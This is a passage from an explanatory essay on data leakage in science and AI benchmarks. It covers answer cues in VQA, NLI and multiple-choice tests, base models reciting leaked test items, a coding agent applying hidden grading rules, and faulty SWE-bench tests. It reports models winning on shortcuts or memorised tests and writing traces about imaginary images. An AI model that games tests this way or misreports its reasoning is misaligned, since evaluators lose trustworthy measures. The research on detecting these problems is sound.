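| | Joint preparation | They fill in missing values using both sets together |
| | Joint choice of variables | They pick the variables that work best on all the data, including the test data |
| | Duplicates | The same case is in both sets |
| The model uses illegitimate information | No subtypes | A variable stands in for the answer |
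| The test data do not match the claim | Time | The model trains on data from after the test cases |
| | Dependence | Both sets contain the same patients, or otherwise related cases |
| | Biased sample | The test covers one hospital, or leaves out borderline patients, and the claim covers everyone |

The last type, biased samples, is leakage only in a loose sense. Leaving out borderline cases of autism makes a test easier, but it doesn't give the model any information it shouldn't have. Kapoor and Narayanan include biased samples because they also produce misleading correlations and inflated scores.

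They also checked how much leakage mattered in civil war prediction. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, but several recent papers claimed that more complex models did much better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that tested their predictions on held-out data and shared all their code and data. Four contained leaks, and these were the only four that claimed complex models did better.

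In three of the four studies, the leak came from how the researchers filled in missing values. The fourth used variables that were proxies for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three cases, and in the other their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks affected both kinds of model, but complex models fit accidental patterns more easily and so gained more, which means a leak can make the wrong method score highest even when every method is evaluated on the same test.

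These errors were visible only in the code and data, not in the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leaks when they publish, but they admit that nobody can verify the answers without the code. Publication in a leading journal offers little protection. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* (2023) mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times in about three years before anyone discovered its leak.

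Kapoor and Narayanan's list, last updated in May 2024, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields. The rates in the underlying reviews range from 18 of 122 papers in neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in legal research and all 17 in satellite imaging. The total is probably too low, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. It doesn't measure how common leakage is in science as a whole, because it includes only fields where someone looked for it.

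It also can't show whether researchers have become more careful since. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment* (2025), a review of cancer biomarkers, still describes leakage as a recurring problem in models that search large sets of measurements for signs of disease, though this is an expert judgment rather than a new count. The review adds that most demonstrations of leakage come from research on methods, not from prospective trials of biomarkers. Such trials would be a stronger check, because a model can't train on outcomes that haven't happened yet.

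## 2016 to 2026: Benchmarks that can be answered without the question

Benchmarks for language models can leak in much the same way as the pneumonia X-rays, except that the training and test questions share writers instead of hospitals. A model can learn the writers' habits from the training questions and use them to score higher on the test without learning the task.

Researchers look for such clues with partial-input tests like those on the SAT, hiding the picture or even the question from the model.

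### Questions about pictures

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about photographs. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined VQA, a popular dataset of about 614,000 questions on 204,000 photographs. For questions beginning "Do you see a", a model could score 87% by answering "yes" without reading the rest or looking at the picture. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many".

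Many of the answers were "yes" because the workers wrote the questions while looking at the picture. They rarely asked about a clock tower unless they could see one.

Goyal and colleagues trained one model on the questions alone, and it scored 48.2%. A similar model that also received the pictures scored 54.4%, so the pictures added only about 6 points.

"Making the V in VQA Matter" (2017) describes an attempt to find, for each question, a second, similar photograph that would change the answer. One worker chose it from 24 candidates, and ten others answered the question for the new photograph. A model that can't see the pictures has to give the same answer for both, so it gets at most one of them right. When trained and tested on these balanced pairs, the model without pictures scored 43.0% and the one with pictures 51.6%, so the pictures now added almost 9 points.

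Some of the leak remained. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable second photograph, sometimes because the answer almost never varies (bananas are nearly always yellow). For about 9%, the new photograph had the same answer as the old one. A model that doesn't use the pictures can still earn credit for one half of each pair. Giving credit only when both answers are right would remove most of that unearned credit.

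### A word that gives away the label

In natural language inference, a model reads a sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled neutral. For several natural language inference datasets, researchers showed paid workers a premise and had them write the hypotheses.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral hypothesis is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she is not taking money for any of her sticks.

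All three hypotheses show common habits. To write a true sentence, a worker can make the premise vaguer, for instance by leaving out people's sex or exact number. Adding a purpose makes a sentence that may or may not be true, and adding "not" quickly makes a false one.

Some invented numbers show how much such habits can give away. Suppose there are 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 with each label:

| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Follows |
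|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "not" | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| States a purpose, without "not" | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| Neither | 650 | 650 | 900 |

A classifier that always gives the same label would be right on a third of the 3,000 sentences. One that answers "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "not", and "neutral" otherwise, gets 300 + 950 = 1,250 right, or 42%. If it also checks for purposes and picks the most common label in each row, it gets 300 + 300 + 900 = 1,500 right, or 50%. It does this without using the premises, even though only 800 of the sentences contain either clue.

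Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on hypotheses alone and found that it could do well without any inference between sentences. Always guessing the most common label would have been right only 34% of the time on SNLI, one of their two datasets. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypothesis did significantly better than always guessing the most common label.

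Holding back some sentences for testing doesn't help, because their writers had the same habits as the writers of the training sentences. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) makes this point and also tests models on datasets they weren't trained on, much like testing a pneumonia model at another hospital.

### Clues in newer benchmarks

Modern language models learn from large amounts of general text, and most can take a benchmark without training on its questions. They may therefore have less chance to learn its writers' habits, but the benchmark still contains the clues those habits leave.

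Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks from single words, pairs of adjacent words or measures of readability. They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. Kappa was above 0.2 on 9 benchmarks and above 0.6 on a few, including one about corporate lobbying. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.6 means the classifier is right 80% of the time.

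Pacchiardi and colleagues also checked whether 44 language models did better on the questions that the classifiers got right. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Writer did, though the evidence was moderate. Those questions might just be easier, and the researchers call their findings inconclusive. Changing the suspected words without changing the problem would be a stronger test.

Multiple-choice questions can also contain clues to the answer, because the writer has to invent plausible wrong answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the choices alone, then tested it on questions they had held back. The last column below adjusts for guessing by assuming that the model either works out the answer or picks at random.

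| Benchmark | Chance | Choices alone | Worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
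| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

Several of these are repaired versions of older benchmarks. MMLU-Pro raised the number of choices from four to ten, which lowers the score from blind guessing, but it used a language model to write extra wrong answers. The share of questions that Qwen3-4B could work out from the choices alone rose from 19% to 34%, perhaps because a model's wrong answers have a recognisable style. In the original TruthfulQA, picking the odd one out among four choices often gave the right answer. The revised version has only two choices, so neither can be the odd one out, but Qwen3-4B could still use other clues.

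Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% instead of 41% on MMLU-Pro when given only the answer choices. The figures in the table therefore show how much information the choices contain, and a model that has never been trained on the benchmark may use much less of it. Even a model that can answer from the choices alone may not rely on them alone when it also has the question.

### Working out the missing question

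A model might also succeed from the choices alone by inferring the question and using the knowledge that the question was meant to test. Suppose the choices are a soda can, a Styrofoam plate, motor oil and medicine. A model could take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. It could also reason that the question is probably about recycling, and that the can is the one thing most people can recycle.

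In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue that a high score from the choices alone does not prove a flaw. They tested 12 language models on MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a benchmark of school science, both with the question and with only the answer choices. All 12 did well above chance from the choices alone, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC. Letting the models reason step by step before answering improved most results when they had the question, but only 15 of 36 results when they did not.

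A model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, gives some idea of how it chose. One researcher sorted the strategies in 180 traces from ARC into five kinds, and a second independently labelled 20 of the traces, with 93% agreement. Some models used shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what the choices had in common, or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

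A model may write reasons in its trace that had nothing to do with its answer. Balepur and colleagues therefore checked that another model could predict the answer from the trace, which it did more than 90% of the time, and that the traces mentioned clues the researchers had planted in the choices. These checks make the traces useful evidence, but they can't rule out that a model also relied on something it left out.

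*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a routine check that relies less on the trace. Three leading models answer from the choices alone, then write down what they think the question was. If most of them answer correctly, another model compares the guessed question with the real one. BenchMarker counts a shortcut only when the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong.

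This reduces the share of suspicious questions in TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. Across 12 benchmarks, BenchMarker still found shortcuts in 12% of MMLU, 23% of SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and 31% of HellaSwag. These are rough estimates, because the best judging model matched people's labels on 82% of a sample of questions, and calling every question sound would have matched 64%.

The check can also fail when a model remembers a benchmark question from its training data. The model can reconstruct the question from the choices, and BenchMarker then counts the success as legitimate. This could matter for TruthfulQA, since a separate part of the audit found 47% of its questions online. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger say they cannot rule out memorization either, although none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word.

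Balepur's two teams and Chandak's seem to disagree mainly about what a high score from the choices alone means. Chandak and colleagues also got above-chance scores from even smaller models that only classify text. These models are unlikely to have reconstructed many questions, so their scores are good evidence that the choices contain statistical clues. The traces and BenchMarker suggest that leading models that haven't been trained on those clues often do something more sensible than exploit them.

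The effect on scores seems smaller too. In BenchMarker, removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten models. But Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found that a few models answering without step-by-step reasoning scored about as well on SuperGPQA from the choices alone as with the question. For those models, the full score is very weak evidence of graduate-level knowledge. The gap between their two scores widened when they reasoned first.

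### What the remedies cost

Balanced pairs work for photographs because benchmark makers can often change the picture and keep the question. Most exam questions have nothing comparable to swap, so benchmark makers have tried other fixes.

One remedy is to filter out every question that a model can answer without the full input. But a filter removes only the clues that its model can use. An untrained model that sees only the choices scores lower on GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself, but Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored higher on GoldenSwag. Filtering on the score alone may also remove sound questions whose subject a knowledgeable model can guess.

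Teachers have long tried to make multiple-choice questions fair by keeping the choices similar in content. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger applied this rule to a question about which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the other objects belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model incorrectly chose the glass bottle. This single example shows how researchers can use a model's reasoning trace to find the part of a question that needs rewriting.

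Rewriting thousands of questions is harder. BenchMarker includes 19 such rules and tested whether three language models could repair TruthfulQA questions that broke them. The repairs cut the share of questions with two or more errors from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but introduced a new error in more than half of the questions. In one MMLU-Pro question with the right answer "zero", a language model added the choice "does not change", which means the same thing, so a model taking the test can choose a correct answer and be marked wrong. By BenchMarker's assessment, 22% of MMLU-Pro's questions had more than one right answer, compared with 10% for MMLU. A repair can therefore lower scores without making the test better.

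Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the choices. In their method, *answer matching*, the model being tested sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether this answer means the same as a reference answer. This is much easier than judging the answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't need to solve the problem.

They measured how well each grading method agreed with the correct grade, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On a set of hard mathematics problems, where software can check the answers, multiple choice scored only 0.26, mostly because models got marks for problems they couldn't solve without the answer options. A large model grading the answers scored 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. Even a very small model scored 0.97 with a reference answer.

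Answer matching also costs no more than multiple choice, because models write longer answers when they have choices to go through. Its main drawback is that many questions can't be used, because they make no sense without their choices ("Which of these is true?") or have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than half of the questions from the two benchmarks they converted, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of the rest. They did not test whether a model could get credit by giving several answers at once.

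Scores on the remaining questions from one of these, GPQA-Diamond, fell by more than 20% compared with multiple choice, and the best model got about 60%. Leakage doesn't explain all of the drop, because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, for people as well as models. A test may reasonably measure recognition, but the lower score is a better guide to how a model will do when people ask it questions without supplying four choices.

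### Image benchmarks without the images

Removing the answer choices can't help if the question itself gives away the answer. Goyal and colleagues found this problem in VQA, and ten years later it is still common in tests of vision.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, but that figure includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, which they ran with four choices per question, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with the images and 48% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%, about a third of GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images. The text alone raised the model's score 23 points above chance, which is still a very large leak, and the images added another 28 points.

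The team's most striking result came from training a small text-only model on about 573,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The text model they started from came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions. The trained model may have learned some real medical knowledge, such as which findings are common, but it cannot have learned to read an X-ray.

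The wording of a partial-input test also affects the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it generally scored lower than when they said nothing. Researchers who announce the missing image may underestimate the leak. Without the warning, models often described an imaginary picture in detail and reasoned from it. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on reasoning traces, since a trace about an imaginary X-ray can look just like one about a real X-ray.

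To clean a benchmark, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in the three benchmarks they tried. The filter is too strict, because it also removes lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently on five-choice questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of them, so the filter would discard about half of a benchmark that had no leak. The remaining questions are also biased against the same three models. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five choices, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. GPT-5.1 had answered every remaining question wrong without the image, and a model that makes little use of the image will tend to repeat its mistakes.

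In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a gentler filter that averages over several attempts. They asked five models each question eight times without the image, and removed the question if the models were right more than 50% of the time, or 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 41% of the 23,250 questions in 18 benchmarks. On AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams, the models averaged 67% before filtering without seeing a diagram.

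Yuan and colleagues also removed very easy and faulty questions, which left 7,262. Average scores fell by 20.3%, but the ranking of 27 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new rankings. In *Mirage*, the rankings changed on two of the three cleaned benchmarks, but the paper ranked only three strong models, and models of similar strength switch places much more easily than a weak model overtakes a strong one.

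In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) examined MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions left after its makers removed those that models could answer without images. On 20.2% of the 1,500 questions, three models were on average no more accurate with the image than without it.

Again, much of this result is due to chance. When Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the no-image results among the questions, 17.0% still showed no gain, so the excess was only 3.2 percentage points. On more than half of the no-gain questions, every model was wrong both with and without the image, which suggests that those questions were hard rather than leaked. The excess was largest in mathematics and science, where knowledge can most easily replace the picture. MMStar's filter seems to have worked fairly well, at least against these three models, although one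 of them often gave no usable answer without an image, which could hide some of the leakage.

Some newer benchmarks have done better from the start. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored 34 to 61 percentage points lower without the image, even on the easiest form of the questions. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 45% to 20% without the image, though some questions could still be answered from their text. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) presents a Polish benchmark and includes one test without the image and another without the question.

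Removing only part of the image is less informative. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that two models given a random quarter of the image data lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE, a test of whether an object is in a picture. But a quarter of the data, scattered over the whole scene, may well be enough to show that the picture contains a dog.

Removing the whole image doesn't show why a model can still answer correctly. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy significantly. The name doesn't describe what is in a picture, but it could help a model recall the benchmark's usual patterns, or the answers themselves if they were in its training data.

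## 2020 to 2026: Test answers in the training data and within reach during the test

A parent can prepare a child for an exam by practising similar problems with her, which schools encourage, or by showing her the paper beforehand, which they punish. A language model can be prepared for a benchmark in either way. Training on the test task is like practising similar problems, and contamination is like seeing the paper. Outsiders struggle to tell which kind of preparation a model has had, because most developers don't publish their training data. A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test.

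### The same practice for every model

In the 2010s, benchmarks came with their own training questions, and researchers usually trained each model on the same questions before testing it. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they mostly switched to *few-shot prompting*, which puts a few solved examples in front of the question. Developers now choose their own training data, so one model may have been trained on hundreds of thousands of questions similar to those on the test and another on almost none.

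Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Some of it is deliberate, as when the developers of Qwen 1.5 mixed examples of instructions and responses into the model's general training text. It can also be indirect, as when the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark results to choose among several mixtures of training text.

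They tested 56 base models, which have learned from general text but which nobody has yet tuned to follow instructions. They compared models from before and after November 2023, roughly when developers' reports began to mention these practices. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems in mathematics. Leaving out random noise, their formula for a model's accuracy was

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

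Here r is the score from random guessing, C is the amount of training computation, and c is the point on the log scale below which models score no better than chance. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained much more from the practice, and some that had scored no better than chance improved by more than ten points.

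To check the method, the researchers deliberately created an unfair advantage. They took older models and gave practice to only one of two copies of each. The practised copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When both copies then got the same further practice, the gap fell to 0.6 points.

A change of format gave a clue to what the newer models had learned. MMLU normally lists four choices and asks the model to pick one. In the *cloze* format, the model doesn't see the list, and its answer is whichever choice it rates as the likeliest continuation of the question. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points:

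| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models led only when the questions were multiple choice, so they were probably just better at that format. If they had memorised the answers to these benchmarks, they should have led in both formats, unless they had memorised only the answer letters. Small models often have a strong bias towards choice A, and a model that keeps picking A will score at chance however much it has learned.

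For MMLU, the practice mostly made models familiar with a question type, which is irrelevant if the test is meant to measure knowledge. GSM8K is less clear, because 600,000 mathematics problems probably teach some mathematics. A newer model that could already solve word problems had a real skill, even if older models could acquire it easily.

Before equal practice, Qwen 1.5 had looked better than Llama 2 at every level of computation, and all the Pythia models had scored no better than chance. After it, the three families followed much the same trend. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured by the best accuracy at each level of computation, shrank to about a sixth. Newer models still have the practical advantage of often being smaller. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of computation in training, and it takes far less computation to run.

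### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability *emergent* when small models do no better than chance and larger ones abruptly start to succeed. Such abilities are hard to forecast because scores that all sit at 25%, the chance level on MMLU, show no trend to extrapolate. The older models began to beat chance on MMLU at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, about the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After practice on 64,000 questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million. A straight line on a log scale explained 63% of the variation in their accuracy before the practice and 95% after it.

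Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the jump on MMLU remained when they used a score that gives partial credit for the probability a model assigns to each choice. Others had attributed emergence to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model no credit for getting closer to the right answer. At least on this test, part of the apparent sudden gain in knowledge probably came from models learning to handle the format.

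### What equal practice assumes

The adjustment only works if practice has diminishing returns. Suppose practice can add at most 20 points to a score of 50, and every 50,000 questions add half of the remaining gain. An older model has had no practice, and an equally able newer one has practiced on 100,000 questions.

| Extra practice for both | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 65.0 | 15.0 |
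| 100,000 questions | 65.0 | 68.8 | 3.8 |
| 200,000 questions | 68.8 | 69.7 | 0.9 |

If every practice question kept adding the same amount to the score, the gap would stay at 15 points however long the practice continued. The older models caught up, which is some evidence that the gains from practice level off.

The method also assumes that practice after general training works like practice during it. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by their accuracy and computation. On GSM8K, it was right 74% of the time before the older models practised and 52% afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

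Practice under the standard settings made the Qwen 2 models and four other newer models worse, so the researchers had to train them more gently. If some harm remained, the adjustment would make newer models look too weak. To check, the researchers searched for the best settings on MMLU for the newer models alone, and the gap was still half a point. The estimate for GSM8K is less precise. The newer models' remaining advantage has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the study could have missed a real improvement of 5 or 6 points.

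Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their proposal to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and athletes everywhere took it up. The comparison suits someone choosing a base model to train further. Someone who wants to use a model without further training should care more about the unadjusted score, just as a school choosing a pupil for a class that starts next week should care about what she can do now.

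### Base models that recite the test

Practising similar problems won't cancel the advantage of a model that has already seen the test. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues looked for this advantage with GSM1k, a set of new problems modelled on GSM8K. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on the new problems, while one that had learned arithmetic should do about equally well on both sets. The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, and the researchers who rebuilt ImageNet found that this is difficult to arrange.

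Researchers can also test a model's memory more directly by giving it the first half of a test question and checking whether it supplies the rest. But a model that predicts text well might do this without having seen the question.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (November 2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, avoided this problem by giving the model no part of the item they were looking for. Their method uses a base model's tendency to continue whatever text it is given. The input contains a few solved examples and one new question, and the software normally stops the model once it has answered. Qin and colleagues removed the stop. Because the text so far looks like a quiz, the model tends to write more questions. If it has never seen the benchmark, it has to make them up.

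ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, often answered a test question and then wrote out other real questions from the same test. After answering problem 66 of HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, it wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order with the benchmark's own solutions, and reproduced the misspelling "examble". In one run on OpenBookQA, a test of basic science, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the test exactly, along with their choices and correct answers.

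The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the output contained the whole question, any choices or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but didn't accept paraphrases. These are some of the results for four base models on 20 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
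| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can often write the other without having seen it in training. Qin and colleagues say that a match between the model's output and the test sentence is therefore not evidence of leakage.

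For the other benchmarks, a high figure is very strong evidence of contamination, because a model could not plausibly produce 158 programming problems word for word without having seen them. A low figure is much weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated, because the method detects only what the model writes before it reaches its output limit. The results also do not show how the items got into the training data. ERNIE reproduces them in order, which suggests that it was trained on a copy of the test file, but Baidu could have collected that file from the web without noticing.

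### What remains when leaked items count as wrong

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's scores, marking every leaked item wrong and keeping the total number of items the same. The averages over the 20 benchmarks changed like this:

| Model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
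| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, so its lead depends on leaked items. It may not be the weakest of the four, though, because it might have solved many of those items without the leak. Its adjusted score on OpenBookQA is 14.2%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four choices. The other three models scored between 88% and 96% on that test without reciting a single complete item.

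The published figures allow a better comparison. If p is the share of items that leaked, a the accuracy on those items and u the accuracy on the rest, then

original score = p × a + (1 − p) × u

adjusted score = (1 − p) × u

Dividing the adjusted score by 1 − p gives u. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, of which 427 leaked. An adjusted score of 14.2% means 71 right answers among the other 73 questions, or 97%. The same arithmetic for three benchmarks gives:

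| ERNIE's results on | Original | Adjusted | On leaked items | On the rest | Original scores of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% | 88% to 96% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% | 72% to 85% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% | 48% to 51% |

The inflation is clearest on GPQA-Main. ERNIE got 76% of the leaked questions right but only 50% of the others, which is about what its competitors score on the whole test. If it would have got 50% of the leaked questions right without seeing them, the leak raised its score by about 9 points, but the adjustment subtracts 26. The same calculation for OpenBookQA gives an effect of about one point.

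These estimates could be wrong too. Short, easy questions may be more likely to turn up in a model's output. ERNIE may also have memorised some of "the rest" without reciting them, which could explain why it did so well on the remaining OpenBookQA questions.

The adjusted average also contains errors unrelated to ability. Qin and colleagues marked the WinoGrande matches wrong despite their own warning about them, which accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost. The matching rule also misses some leaks. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's questions with stricter tests, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the questions but only 6.1% together with the exact HumanEval+ solution, so it kept nearly all of its score. If reciting the question alone counted as a leak, ERNIE's average would fall to 60.93 instead of 68.55. The adjusted score is therefore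 useful for checking whether a ranking depends on leaked items, but it is neither an estimate of the model's score on a clean test nor a reliable minimum.

### Coding agents and hidden rules

Reciting a test is a good sign of contamination in a base model, but a less useful one in a coding agent, which works through a programming task by running commands and editing files. Researchers have instead looked for agents that follow an old version of a task after someone has changed it.

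Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase file names. They found that these small changes sharply lowered many agents' scores. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison on 89 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

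Qin and colleagues think that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. That is plausible, but the altered tasks also add a requirement that the models could get wrong. If human programmers who had seen neither version also scored 13 points lower on the altered tasks, the drop would show only that those tasks were harder. Even if the models did overfit, the cause could be heavy practice on similar tasks rather than contamination.

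Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker published more specific evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro in a November 2026 report that has not been peer-reviewed. They tested the model on Terminal-Bench, which grades an agent's work with hidden tests. In 23.3% of attempts, the model's output included grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. This never happened with the previous model, Kimi K3. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro still applied the old rule.

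Qin and colleagues repeated part of this study too, with one attempt per task and another model judging the output:

| Tasks on which the model stated a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 | 1 of 63 |
| When asked to list its instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

In one task, the model had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. This example is weaker than it looks, because harmony textbooks give fairly standard ranges for the four voices, and a model could have learned them there. The experiment with the edited task is more convincing, because knowing standard practice doesn't explain why a model would ignore what the task says. Like Pfungst with the horse, the researchers changed the true answer, and the response still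 followed the suspected cue.

### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, was for a time the leading test of coding agents. Its 500 tasks come from open-source software projects. In each task, the agent gets a project's code and an issue, usually a user's bug report, and hidden tests check the agent's fix. The original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

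In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company would stop using the benchmark because of training leakage and faulty tests, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

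Leakage can help a model pass faulty tests that would reject an honest solution. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every solution that didn't match some unstated detail, a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. A higher score would then suggest that the model remembered the details. In practice the limit is less sharp, since a faulty test may accept some honest solutions.

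Tests can also be too lenient. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written solutions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. They approved only 68% of the original human fixes when they saw them again, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After this adjustment, the approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected code was untidy, and some didn't fix the bug.

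This inflates scores without any information leaking to the agents, because the tests did not check everything that a maintainer cares about. Incomplete tests and contamination are separate problems, so fixing one would not fix the other.

### Finding the answer during the test

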